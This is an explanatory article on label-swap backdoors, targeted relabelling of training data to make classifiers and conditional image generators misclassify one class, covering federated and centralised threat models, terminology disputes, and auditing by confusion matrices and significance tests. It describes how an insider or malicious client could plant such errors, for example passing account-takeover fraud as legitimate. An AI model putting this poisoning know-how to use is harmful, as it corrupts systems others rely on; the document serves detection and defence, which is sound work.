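# Label-swap backdoors in federated and centralised training

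## What a label-swap backdoor is

A label-swap backdoor is an error that someone plants in a classifier by relabelling training examples of one class as another, without changing the examples themselves. After training, the model assigns ordinary inputs of the first class to the second but still classifies most other inputs correctly.

A bank might train a model to sort card payments into legitimate ones and several kinds of fraud, including account takeover, in which a thief gets hold of a customer's login. An employee who prepares the training data changes the label on past account-takeover payments to "legitimate". The amounts, times and merchants remain accurate, so a colleague who checks the records against the ledger finds nothing wrong. A model trained on enough of these records will pass new account-takeover payments as legitimate, even if the thief uses no disguise or secret signal.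 The model still catches other frauds, so its overall accuracy may hardly change. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, name evading fraud detection and spam filters as motives for targeted attacks on training data, and the survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) describes label flipping against Android malware detection.

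### How labels shape a model

In supervised classification, a model learns from examples that already carry labels. It turns an input $x$ into a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest. Training adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, to make a loss small. The common choice of loss is cross-entropy, which for $n$ training examples is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

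where $y_i$ is the label on example $x_i$. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the label on file. Whether that label is true does not enter the formula, and that is all the opening a label swap needs. An account-takeover payment with the label "legitimate" moves the parameters towards classifying such payments as legitimate.

The software minimises the loss in small steps. At each step, it takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. One pass through all the data is an epoch. In centralised training, a single organisation gathers the whole dataset and runs these steps itself, so it can check any example's label.

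Federated training removes that possibility. The data stay with the clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks, and a server coordinates training in rounds. In each round, the server sends the current global parameters $\theta_r$ to some or all of the clients. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data, for example for one epoch, and sends back its update $\Delta_k$, which is its new parameters minus $\theta_r$. The server combines the updates, adds the result to the global parameters and begins the next round. In the image-classifier experiments in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020), the server picked 5 of 50 clients each round and stopped after 200 rounds.

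The standard rule for combining updates is FedAvg, short for federated averaging:

$$\theta_{r+1} = \theta_r + \sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of examples that client $k$ holds and $n$ is the total over the clients in that round. An older variant, FedSGD, has each client report after every gradient step; under FedAvg, as Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning*, explain, clients take several steps locally before they report, which saves communication.

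To use the weights $n_k/n$, the server must rely on each client to report how much data it holds, and Fung and colleagues point out that a dishonest client can inflate this figure by cloning its examples. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2023) therefore gives every client the same weight. The drawback is that a client with fifty examples then counts as much as one with five thousand.

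Clients' data may also differ in kind. If the clients' examples all come from one distribution, the data are IID (independent and identically distributed). Tolpegin and colleagues arranged this by dividing the training images among clients at random. Fung and colleagues did the opposite, giving each of ten honest clients the images of a single handwritten digit, so only one honest client had any images of a 1. Krauß and Dmitrienko distinguish data that are uneven within each client but similar from client to client from data that differ across clients, with some clients missing some classes entirely. They consider the second case more realistic, and it makes an unusual update much harder to interpret.

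### The definition and its variants

Choose a source class $s$ and a different target class $t$. The attacker controls the labels of some set of training examples. For every example $(x, y)$ in that set, the attacker replaces the label $y$ with

$$\tilde{y} = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } y = s,\\ y & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and leaves $x$ as it is. This is the definition that Tolpegin and colleagues give for federated clients, and it carries over to centralised training without change. They write the attack as $s \rightarrow t$; in their airplane → bird example, each malicious client labels all its pictures of airplanes as birds.

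"Every example" refers to the attacker's own data. The relabelled share is the fraction of source-class training examples, across all data holders, that carry the target label, and it is usually much smaller than 100%. If 5 of 50 clients relabel all their airplanes and the airplane images are spread evenly across clients, the relabelled share is about 10%.

The rule above is one-way relabelling. In a two-way swap, the attacker also labels examples of $t$ as $s$, so the planted error runs in both directions. The difference matters when auditing a dataset by counting labels, because one-way relabelling lowers the count for $s$ and raises the count for $t$, whereas a two-way swap between classes of equal size leaves both counts unchanged.

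An attacker can also relabel only a subgroup of the source class. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) includes an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, in which the attackers inserted pictures of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck". The planted error affects planes in that airline's colours but not planes in general. When the subgroup has a recognisable natural feature, many authors call the attack a semantic backdoor. A test of the source class as a whole may miss it.

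A label swap differs from random label noise. *FedNIA* (2025), a paper on defending federated training, gives formulas for an untargeted and a targeted mislabelling scheme. In the untargeted scheme, each label is wrong with some probability $\gamma$, whatever its class. In the targeted scheme, the same probability applies only to examples of one chosen class. The targeted scheme is still looser than the definition above, because the wrong labels may be any other class, while a label swap specifies both the source class and the target class. Random noise spreads its errors over many pairs of classes, and for any one pair the correct labels usually far outnumber the wrong ones. A swap puts all the wrong labels on one pair, so a number of errors that would be harmless as noise can be enough to change how the model classifies the source class.

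### Who can carry it out

In centralised training, the attacker could be any person or system that sets labels, or anyone who can edit them afterwards. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, single out two arrangements that give an outsider control of the labels but not the data, namely annotation by crowd workers and distillation, in which a second model, the teacher, produces the labels. A data supplier or an insider with write access to the training set controls both inputs and labels. How much harm each can do depends first on how many source-class examples they handle. One crowd worker among hundreds handles few, while a single supplier may provide every example of a rare class.

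In federated training, the attacker is a client or someone who controls several. Tolpegin and colleagues write that an attacker can gain control of clients by adding their own devices, compromising those of honest participants, or bribing the owners. Fung and colleagues focus on the first method, which they call a sybil attack, where one adversary joins under many names. Lyu and colleagues distinguish federations of businesses, which have a few members who take part often, from federations of consumer devices, where the server draws on thousands or millions of clients and seldom picks the same one repeatedly. One dishonest hospital in a group of eight can therefore have more influence on training than one dishonest phone.

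According to Tolpegin and colleagues, a client that flips labels does not have to know the overall distribution of the data, the model's architecture or the loss function, and it runs the training software as supplied. They stress that a non-expert could do it with almost no time or energy. Wan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning*, add that the attacker does not have to know the server's aggregation rule either. The one real requirement is examples of the source class. If that class is airplanes, a client with no airplanes in its data has nothing to relabel. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) describes this dependence on the compromised client's own data as a main limitation of the method.

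The threat model for a plain label swap assumes that the attacker changes labels but then trains honestly, and that the server is honest. It excludes model poisoning, in which a client tampers with the update itself, for example by multiplying it so that it outweighs the other clients' updates. Lyu and colleagues judge model poisoning generally more effective than data poisoning, but it takes more skill and access.

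Researchers disagree about how easy label flipping is to detect. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) describe it as easy to perform and hard to detect. Wan and colleagues say it is easy to detect because flipped data make the client's update a marked outlier. Both can be right, since an outlier stands out among clients with similar data but much less among clients whose data differ anyway. Wan and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves when they discuss non-IID data.

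An auditor cannot tell from the labels alone whether a swap was deliberate. An annotator who misunderstands the instructions for two similar classes produces the same pattern as a saboteur, and the model learns the same error.

### The word "backdoor"

Authors disagree on whether relabelling alone makes a backdoor. Many keep the word for attacks with a trigger, a pattern the attacker adds to inputs to cause the error. Fung and colleagues, followed by Lyu and colleagues, treat label flipping and backdoors as separate types of targeted attack: label flipping leaves the features of the data unchanged, while a backdoor marks them with a secret pattern. *DART* (2024) tests both on the same task. For label flipping, the experimenters changed every label 7 in the training data to 4. For the backdoor, they drew a 10 × 10 pixel X in the corner of the training images of class 4, so that the model would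 classify any image with the X as a 4 and behave normally otherwise. *GShield* (2025) keeps the same division, and in *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) the trigger is a small blue cap above a stop sign. The narrow usage makes sense because a model with a trigger-based backdoor shows no fault until the trigger appears, at a time the attacker chooses, whereas any ordinary example of the source class can expose a label swap.

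Other authors define a backdoor by its purpose. Krauß and Dmitrienke treat "targeted poisoning" and "backdoor" as synonyms, although their definition still mentions triggers. Wan and colleagues class label flipping as one of two kinds of data-poisoning backdoor, the other being trigger-based, because in both the attacker corrupts the training data to steer the model towards a chosen class while it still performs its main task. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack* uses a similar scheme with label flipping, triggers and model injection. Label flipping does not fit perfectly, because Wan and colleagues also say that a backdoored model behaves normally on benign inputs. An unaltered fraudulent payment is a benign input in that sense, yet the label-swapped model misclassifies it.

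*A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a third term, "label reversal attack", and gives "dirty label attack" as another name for it, because the attacker changes the labels and leaves the features clean. "Dirty-label" is a poor search term because Lyu and colleagues use it for a subtype of backdoor attack, while *GShield* uses it for a subtype of label flipping. The survey also reserves "clean label" for backdoors in general, although many trigger attacks change the label too.

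From here on, "label-swap backdoor" means a targeted error that someone plants by relabelling examples of a source class as a target class, without changing the inputs. This definition takes the broad side of the dispute over what counts as a backdoor because the error is deliberate, confined to one pair of classes and easy to miss in an overall accuracy figure, and an auditor has to search for it much as they would for a hidden trigger. "Trigger-based backdoor" refers to the narrow sense. Most research on label swaps calls them "targeted label flipping", which is the term to use when searching for the original papers.

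FLIP, a recent attack that Dey and Islam examine, also changes only labels, but the backdoor it plants needs a trigger at test time. FLIP is therefore a trigger-based backdoor by the definition above. The attacker chooses which labels to change so that training on clean images imitates training on images with the trigger. With 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels changed, the model classified 99.7% of source-class test images with the trigger as the attacker's chosen class. In the truck → deer version, 1,297 of the changed labels were on truck images and 1,209 were changed to "deer", so an auditor who found them could easily mistake them for a partial label swap.

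### Where the attack comes from

Research on hostile labels began with support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) considered applications such as spam filtering and intrusion detection, where attackers have a reason to corrupt the training data. They showed that an adversary could subvert the learning process and proposed a correction to the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between examples from which the machine learns. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) treated the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker can change a limited number of labels and looks for the changes that do the most damage. The two groups then tested such attacks together on linear and non-linear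 machines in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2014).

The attacker in the 2012 paper wanted to cause as many errors as possible, of any kind. Research on poisoning in centralised training later covered targeted attacks too, and in 2018 Fung and colleagues described label flipping between chosen classes as one of the two prevalent forms of attack. They extended it to federated training, using malicious clients that held only images of the digit 1 labelled as 7. Adding two such clients to ten honest ones was enough to make the final model classify nearly all 1s as 7s. Tolpegin and colleagues then studied a weaker attacker, whose malicious clients could change only the labels on their own devices. They found that a small minority of these clients could lower the model's accuracy on the source class.

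## How to test a model for a label swap

To detect a label swap, an auditor assembles a trusted set of source-class examples whose true labels they know and runs the model on them. They then tabulate the predictions in a confusion matrix, compare each cell with the same cell for a clean model, and work out whether any increase is too large to be due to chance.

### The trusted set

A trusted set is a small collection of examples whose labels the defender has verified. It has to come from outside the labelling process under suspicion. Suppose a bank splits its payment records at random into training and test data after a dishonest employee has relabelled some of them. Some of the false labels end up in the test data, where the bank counts the model as correct when it calls those payments legitimate. It is safer to have people who took no part in the original labelling label a fresh sample.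 (Checking the training labels themselves is a separate job, best done before training.)

The test set needs enough examples of every class, which a random sample may not provide. If one payment in a thousand is an account takeover, 10,000 random payments will include about ten. The bank would do better to collect several hundred confirmed takeovers and a similar number of every other kind of payment.

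In federated training, the server may have very little data of its own. In one set of experiments in *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (Kirilenko, Fenoglio et al., 2026), the server had ten examples per class, which it used to score clients' updates. That is too few for the test described here, as the arithmetic below shows. A server with no data can ask clients to report the model's accuracy on their own data, but a malicious client can report a false figure.

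### Reading the confusion matrix

Let $N_{ij}$ be the number of trusted examples of class $i$ that the model predicts as class $j$, and let $n_i$ be the number of trusted examples of class $i$. The table of all the $N_{ij}$ is the confusion matrix. Correct predictions lie on its diagonal, and each cell off the diagonal counts one kind of mistake. For a source class $s$ and a target class $t$, three rates matter:

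$$\text{source-class recall} = \frac{N_{ss}}{n_s}, \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{N_{st}}{n_s}, \qquad \text{background confusion rate} = \frac{N^{0}_{st}}{n_s}.$$

Here $N^{0}_{st}$ is the count for a clean model on the same trusted examples. The background rate is necessary because clean models also make mistakes, especially between similar classes. An attack success rate of 10% would be alarming for trucks and frogs but might be normal for cats and dogs.

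The clean model can be an earlier version from before the suspect data arrived, or a new one that the auditor trains on data from sources they trust. Using an earlier version avoids training another model, but that version may already contain the swap. If there is no clean model, the auditor can compare the $s \rightarrow t$ cell with the $t \rightarrow s$ cell, since one-way relabelling inflates only one of them. This check is weaker because a model without a backdoor can also make one of these errors more often than the other, and a two-way swap inflates both cells.

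Take a classifier with ten classes and 1,000 trusted images of each. The clean model has 90% recall on every class. In the suspect model, recall on the source class has fallen to 20%, and the other nine classes are unchanged. The source-class rows of the two confusion matrices might look like this:

| Model | Predicted as source | Predicted as target | Predicted as one of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
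| Clean | 900 | 20 | 80 |
| Suspect | 200 | 730 | 70 |

The attack success rate is 73%, against a background rate of 2%. Nearly all the misclassified images went to one class, which points to a swap. If the 700 images had been spread over all nine wrong classes, poor-quality source data would be a more likely explanation.

A label swap lowers overall accuracy much less than it lowers source-class recall. The suspect model gets 700 more images wrong out of 10,000, so its accuracy drops by 7 points, from 90% to 83%. With 100 classes of 1,000 images each, the same 700 extra errors would lower accuracy by 0.7 points. In general, the drop in accuracy equals the fall in source-class recall multiplied by the source class's share of the test set. For the bank, where one payment in a thousand is a takeover, the same fall in recall would lower accuracy by 0.07 points.

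Kirilenko and colleagues found the same pattern. Four of their 20 clients relabelled class 1 as class 0 in CIFAR-10, and they tested various rules for combining the clients' updates. Overall accuracy was 82.8% with trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging, and 82.5% with Multi-Krum, which averages only the updates closest to their neighbours. Although overall accuracy was nearly the same, the attack success rate was 9.9% with trimmed mean and 0.7% with Multi-Krum. This rate is the raw fraction of class-1 images predicted as class 0, so ordinary confusion between the two classes may account for some of the 0.7%.

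A low attack success rate can also be misleading. When Kirilenko and colleagues repeated the attack on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, the attack success rate under Krum, a rule that keeps a single client's update, was 0.0%, but the model's overall accuracy was 4.5%. The model rarely predicted anything correctly, so the absence of one particular mistake meant little. Checking source-class recall helps avoid this mistake, because a model that has stopped working scores badly on it.

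### Deciding whether the change exceeds chance

A trusted set is a sample, and another sample would give slightly different rates. For a cell with observed rate $\hat p$ out of $n$ examples, the Wilson interval gives an approximate 95% range for the true rate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

This interval is more reliable than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors" when the count is small, as it usually is in a clean cell. In the example above, the suspect cell has 730 images out of 1,000, which gives an interval from 70.2% to 75.7%. The clean cell has 20 out of 1,000, which gives an interval from 1.3% to 3.1%, and the gap between the two is too large to be explained by chance.

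Smaller changes need a more sensitive test. Because both models classify the same images, the auditor can ignore every image except those that moved into or out of the cell. If the models differ only by chance, each of these images is as likely to have moved in as out. Suppose the cell grew from 20 images to 28, with 12 moving in and 4 moving out. A fair coin tossed 16 times gives 12 or more heads about 3.8% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold.

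That would be modest evidence if the auditor had picked this pair of classes beforehand, for example because "account takeover" to "legitimate" is the mistake a thief would want. It is not evidence if the auditor looked through the whole matrix and picked the cell that had grown most. A classifier with $C$ classes has $C(C-1)$ ordered pairs, which is 90 for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred. Testing every pair at the 5% level would produce up to about 4.5 false alarms on a clean ten-class model and 495 on a clean hundred-class one.

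The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of pairs. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even though the cells in a row depend on one another. The threshold becomes 0.056% for 90 pairs and 0.0005% for 9,900, so the cell that grew from 20 to 28 no longer counts as a finding.

The correction makes a swap only slightly harder to detect if the trusted set is large. For a pair of classes that a clean model is known to confuse 1% of the time, the table below gives the smallest count in the cell that would pass the threshold in a one-sided binomial test.

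| Trusted images of the source class | One pair chosen beforehand | All 90 pairs | All 9,900 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 (1.6%) | 23 (2.3%) | 28 (2.8%) |
| 100 | 4 (4%) | 6 (6%) | 9 (9%) |
| 10 | 2 (20%) | 3 (30%) | 4 (40%) |

With 1,000 images per class, searching 9,900 pairs instead of one raises the lowest detectable rate from 1.6% to 2.8%. With ten images per class, detecting a swap requires an observed rate of 20% even if the pair was chosen beforehand, and a search of the whole matrix would miss many harmful swaps. An auditor with limited time should therefore use it to verify more examples. If that is impossible, they can use half the trusted set to find the most suspicious pair and the other half to test only that pair.

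These calculations account for chance in the choice of test images, but training is random too. Two clean models trained from different random seeds will differ in some cells. Kirilenko and colleagues ran each experiment with three seeds, and the 9.9% for trimmed mean varied by ±4.1 points. If they measured it on all 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images of the source class, sampling error would account for only about 0.9 points, so most of the spread would have come from training. The spread was larger in one of their FEMNIST results, where the attack success rate was 22.2% ± 38.5 with FLTrust, a rule that compares each update with one the server computes itself. If the second figure is a standard deviation, one of the three runs must have been near 67% and the other two near zero.

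A single clean model is therefore an unreliable baseline for a small change. An auditor with enough compute should train several and compare the suspect cell with their spread. A value above all of theirs is not enough evidence of a swap, and the size of the gap matters more. With five clean models, a sixth equally clean one would have the highest value in about one cell out of six, or about 15 of the 90 off-diagonal cells in a ten-class matrix.

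### Why published results are hard to compare

Published tests of a defence may not replace this work, because "label flipping" refers to several different attacks. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, list three kinds. Random flipping replaces a label with a random one, inverse flipping changes label $l$ to $L-l-1$, where $L$ is the number of classes, and targeted flipping, the kind they use, assigns a chosen label. Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, use a cyclic shift, in which malicious clients change every label $y$ to $y+1$ and the last class wraps round to the first. García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)*, give wrong labels to randomly chosen training examples.

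These attacks change a confusion matrix in very different ways. The table's last column shows how much overall accuracy a ten-class model would lose if recall on every affected class fell from 90% to 20%.

| Version | Rule | Cells that grow | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way relabelling | $s \rightarrow t$ | 1 | 7 points |
| Two-way swap of one pair | $s \leftrightarrow t$ | 2 | 14 points |
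| Inverse | $l \rightarrow L-l-1$ | 10 | 70 points |
| Cyclic shift | $y \rightarrow y+1$, wrapping round | 10 | 70 points |
| Random labels | any wrong label | all 90 | 70 points |

With ten classes, the inverse rule makes five paired swaps at once, exchanging 0 with 9, 1 with 8 and so on. This rule and the cyclic shift test how well training withstands clients whose labels are all wrong. Overall accuracy is a reasonable score for that, and an attack success rate has to be averaged over ten cells. Random labels test resistance to noise, and the attack success rate is meaningless for them because there is no target class. García-Márquez and colleagues therefore class their version as an untargeted attack and score it by accuracy alone.

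Only one-way relabelling and swapping a single pair of classes test what a label-swap backdoor does. A cyclic shift changes every label, so a defence that keeps accuracy high under one has shown that it can handle clients that mislabel every class, which is weak evidence that it would detect clients that mislabel one class in ten.

Even a large gap in overall accuracy doesn't show which classes a model gets wrong. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) report in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* that when 40% of clients flipped labels on CIFAR-10, their method reached 70.5% accuracy and the best rival 62.2%. The 8.3-point difference could mean that the rival misclassified most of one class or a little of all ten, which are very different results for an auditor worried about one particular mistake.

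Papers that report an attack success rate may still use different denominators. Zhang and colleagues divide by the number of "poisoned test samples", which matches the formula above only if those samples are exactly the source-class examples. The choice of classes also matters, because each pair has its own background rate. *DART* used 7 → 4, and Fung and colleagues used 1 → 7. Readers could compute whichever rate they need if a paper printed the source-class row of the confusion matrix for both a clean and an attacked model, along with the number of test images and the number of training runs.

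### Generators that take a label

Measures that ignore labels have the same weakness when the model produces images instead of classifying them. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (Shah and Ghosh, 2026) studies conditional generative adversarial networks, in which a generator makes images of the class a user requests and a second network tries to tell them from real ones. If malicious clients label 3s as 2s, a user who asks for a 2 may get a 3, so the damage appears under the target label, 2.

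They trained such generators with FedAvg across 50 clients, without defences, and raised the number of malicious clients from 0 to 50 in steps of five. The malicious clients relabelled all their 3s as 2s in FEMNIST, 3s as 8s in MNIST (handwritten digits) and cats as dogs in CIFAR-10. In a stronger variant, they also gave the relabelled images five times the normal weight in training.

Shah and Ghosh combine these choices into one number, the poisoning strength $\beta$. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of malicious clients, $p$ the fraction of source images they relabel, $r$ the extra weight, and $\Pi_s$ and $\Pi_t$ the shares of the two classes in the data. Then

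$$\beta = \frac{\alpha p r \Pi_s}{\Pi_t + \alpha p r \Pi_s}, \qquad \tilde P_t = (1-\beta)P_t + \beta P_s,$$

where $P_s$ and $P_t$ are the true distributions of source and target images and $\tilde P_t$ is what the generator learns to produce for the target label. With equal classes, five malicious clients out of 50 give $\beta = 0.09$, or 0.33 with the extra weight.

The analysis measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. For small $\beta$,

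$$\mathrm{KL}(P_s\|\tilde P_t) \approx \mathrm{KL}(P_s\|P_t) - \beta\chi^2, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P_t\|\tilde P_t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2\chi^2,$$

where $\chi^2$ is another measure of how different the two classes are. The formula on the left describes the semantic damage: images made for the target label approach the source class in proportion to $\beta$. The one on the right describes how far those images have moved from the true target distribution, and this grows only with $\beta^2$. The linear term vanishes there because, averaged over the target class, the places where the mixture has too much probability cancel those where it has too little. At $\beta = 0.1$, the damage term is 20 times the deviation term, which is why Shah and Ghosh conclude that the attack is effective but hard to detect.

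Their measurements support this only loosely. On FEMNIST with normal weights, five malicious clients raised the measured deviation from 0.38 to 39.87, while the distance to the source class barely changed (220.99 to 222.87), which is the reverse of the prediction. A quadratic curve through their measured value of 82.09 at $\beta = 0.5$ would give a deviation of about 2.7 for five malicious clients. The measured values are also too large. If the generator produced the mixture, the deviation could never exceed $-\ln(1-\beta)$, or 0.69 at $\beta = 0.5$. Either the generators do not follow the mixture formula or the sample-based divergence estimates are far off, so the quadratic law is best taken as a derivation under idealised conditions.

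Quality scores show more directly than accuracy that averaging over the classes dilutes the damage to one of them. The usual score for image generators is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better generators. With the extra weight, the FID over all CIFAR-10 classes rose from 52.6 to 52.9 when five of the 50 clients were malicious, while the FID for the target class rose from 58.4 to 84.1. When all 50 clients were malicious, the overall FID reached only 56.0, a rise of 6.5%, while the target-class FID reached 149.2.

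Shah and Ghosh doubt that a defender who does not know the target could use this, because noise would hide the signal in a search of all $C(C-1)$ pairs. They do not test that claim, and the defender does not need to search pairs to find the target. The target-class score rises whatever the source, so one score per class is enough, or 62 for FEMNIST instead of 3,782. To find the source as well, the defender can generate a few hundred images for each label and have people or a trusted classifier name what each image shows. Counting the answers gives a confusion matrix of requested against delivered classes, and the tests above apply to it.

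## How much relabelling it takes to change a prediction

In the simplest case, a label swap changes a model's predictions only when more than half of the source-class training examples carry the target label. Below that share, the model becomes less confident about the source class but still predicts it. This threshold follows from the cross-entropy loss. It describes some models well but not others, and it fails most clearly for large networks that memorise their training data.

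### The one-half threshold

Let $r$ be the relabelled share. Suppose the attacker picks the examples at random, so that the relabelled ones look like the rest, and suppose the source and target classes do not overlap. For any source-class input, the label on file is then $t$ with probability $r$ and $s$ with probability $1-r$. If the model gives the target class probability $p$ and the source class $1-p$, its expected loss on that input is

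$$L(p) = -(1-r)\log(1-p) - r\log p.$$

Giving some probability to a third class would only raise the loss, because no source example carries a third label. The minimum lies where the derivative is zero:

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{1-r}{1-p} - \frac{r}{p} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = r.$$

The best-fitting model therefore gives the target class $t$ a probability equal to the relabelled share $r$. Since the predicted class is the one with the highest probability, it changes from $s$ to $t$ when $r$ exceeds one half.

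| Relabelled share | Probability of source | Probability of target | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 | source |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 | target |

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so an attacker who edits existing labels would have to change more than 2,500 of them to outnumber the correct labels. An attacker who can only add new examples needs more than 5,000, because the correctly labelled ones stay in the data. Federated training can have few correctly labelled examples of the source class. In the 1 → 7 attack by Fung and colleagues, only one honest client had images of a 1, and there were two malicious clients, so two thirds of the 1s were relabelled if all three held equal numbers.

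The figure of one half depends on the model choosing the most probable class. A bank might instead flag every payment whose probability of being an account takeover exceeds 5%, and it would keep flagging takeovers until the relabelled share reached 95%. If it blocked payments only when that probability was at least 90%, a relabelled share just over 10% would stop the blocking. The image generators that Shah and Ghosh attacked have no cut-off, because they draw samples from their learned distribution instead of choosing one class.

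### Why random errors do less harm

The same reasoning gives a much higher limit for random label noise. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other $K-1$ classes, the correct label remains the most common as long as $1-\gamma > \gamma/(K-1)$, which means $\gamma < (K-1)/K$. With ten classes, the limit is 90%.

Older research found that deep networks come close to this. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, 2017) obtained over 90% accuracy on MNIST after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one. If the random labels were uniform over the ten digits, about ten of each hundred were correct by chance, so the true digit had about 11 labels against 10 for each wrong digit. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, 2022) proved that classifiers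 which converge to the true class probabilities as the data grow can tolerate evenly spread noise up to $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes.

A label swap sends all its errors to one wrong label, a case neither result covers. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) compared uniform noise with "flip" noise, in which each class has one fixed wrong label, in image classifiers. Accuracy dropped noticeably only when uniform noise approached 90%. With flip noise, the networks were resistant only up to about 50%, beyond which they learned the wrong labels instead of the correct ones. They were trained with early stopping, based on validation accuracy, to keep them from memorising noisy labels.

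### Networks that memorise

The derivation assumes that the model gives every source-class input the same probabilities. A large network can instead fit each training image's label individually, including the false ones, which brings the training loss close to zero. New images then tend to get the label of the training images they resemble.

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, tested the one-way relabelling defined earlier. They relabelled one CIFAR-10 class as another with probabilities ranging from 0 to 1 and trained a large WideResNet until it made no errors on the training labels. An ideal classifier's attack success rate would be zero when less than half of the class was relabelled and 100% when more than half was. The measured rate instead rose roughly in line with the relabelled share. In a related experiment, the only labels were "animal" and "object",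 and 30% of the cats were labelled "object". The trained network misclassified about 30% of test cats, and its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected, although the training labels never identified which animals were cats. Decision trees trained to fit every example behaved the same way on DNA sequences.

Keeping the relabelled share below one half therefore does not protect a model that memorises. A share of 10% can be expected to produce an attack success rate of about 10%, which a bank would notice in its losses if account takeovers were common.

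Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict the most common label among the $k$ training examples closest to an input, help to explain both patterns. Drory and colleagues found that a network's output probabilities resemble the label shares among nearby training images, and Nakkiran and Bansal proved a version of their result for $k=1$. If each neighbour of a source-class input carries the target label with probability $r$, the attack succeeds when more than half of the $k$ neighbours do. The binomial distribution gives these success rates:

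| Neighbours | $r=20\%$ | $r=40\%$ | $r=50\%$ | $r=60\%$ | $r=80\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 98.8% |
| 101 | under 0.1% | 2.1% | 50% | 97.9% | over 99.9% |

When a model relies on a single neighbour, the share of its predictions that change matches the share of examples relabelled, as happened with the WideResNet. A model that averages over a hundred neighbours comes close to the threshold.

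A network can predict the true labels of mislabelled images early in training and memorise the false ones later. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small network on MNIST with some labels replaced by random wrong ones. With 40% of the labels wrong, the network at epoch 5 still predicted the true digit for 95.7% of the mislabelled training images. It began to memorise their false labels around epoch 12, and its accuracy on clean test images fell.

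| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

Accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. By the end of training, it had dropped most of the way to the share of correct labels, and at 80% noise it matched that share. Because the label errors were random, the experiment is better evidence about when memorisation starts than about how much damage a label swap does.

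Memorisation is less of a problem when only a small part of the network can change. Many developers freeze most of a pretrained network (the backbone) and train only the final layer (the head). False labels can then change how the head matches features to labels, but not the features the backbone extracts, as *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) points out. According to *LiLAW* (2025), fine-tuning the whole network is prone to severe overfitting to label noise, and training only a linear head is much less so. When the paper's reweighting method was added to a linear head, accuracy on a version of CIFAR-100 fell only from 80.9% to 76.8% as random label noise rose from zero to 40%.

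### Which examples carry the false labels

The relabelled share is an average over the source class, and it can vary widely within the class. Let $r(x)$ be the relabelled share among training examples similar to an input $x$. The derivation then applies to each kind of input separately, and the prediction changes wherever $r(x)$ exceeds one half. Drory and colleagues give the example of an annotator who labels every poodle as a cat. Even if poodles are a small fraction of dogs, $r(x)$ is 100% for a poodle.

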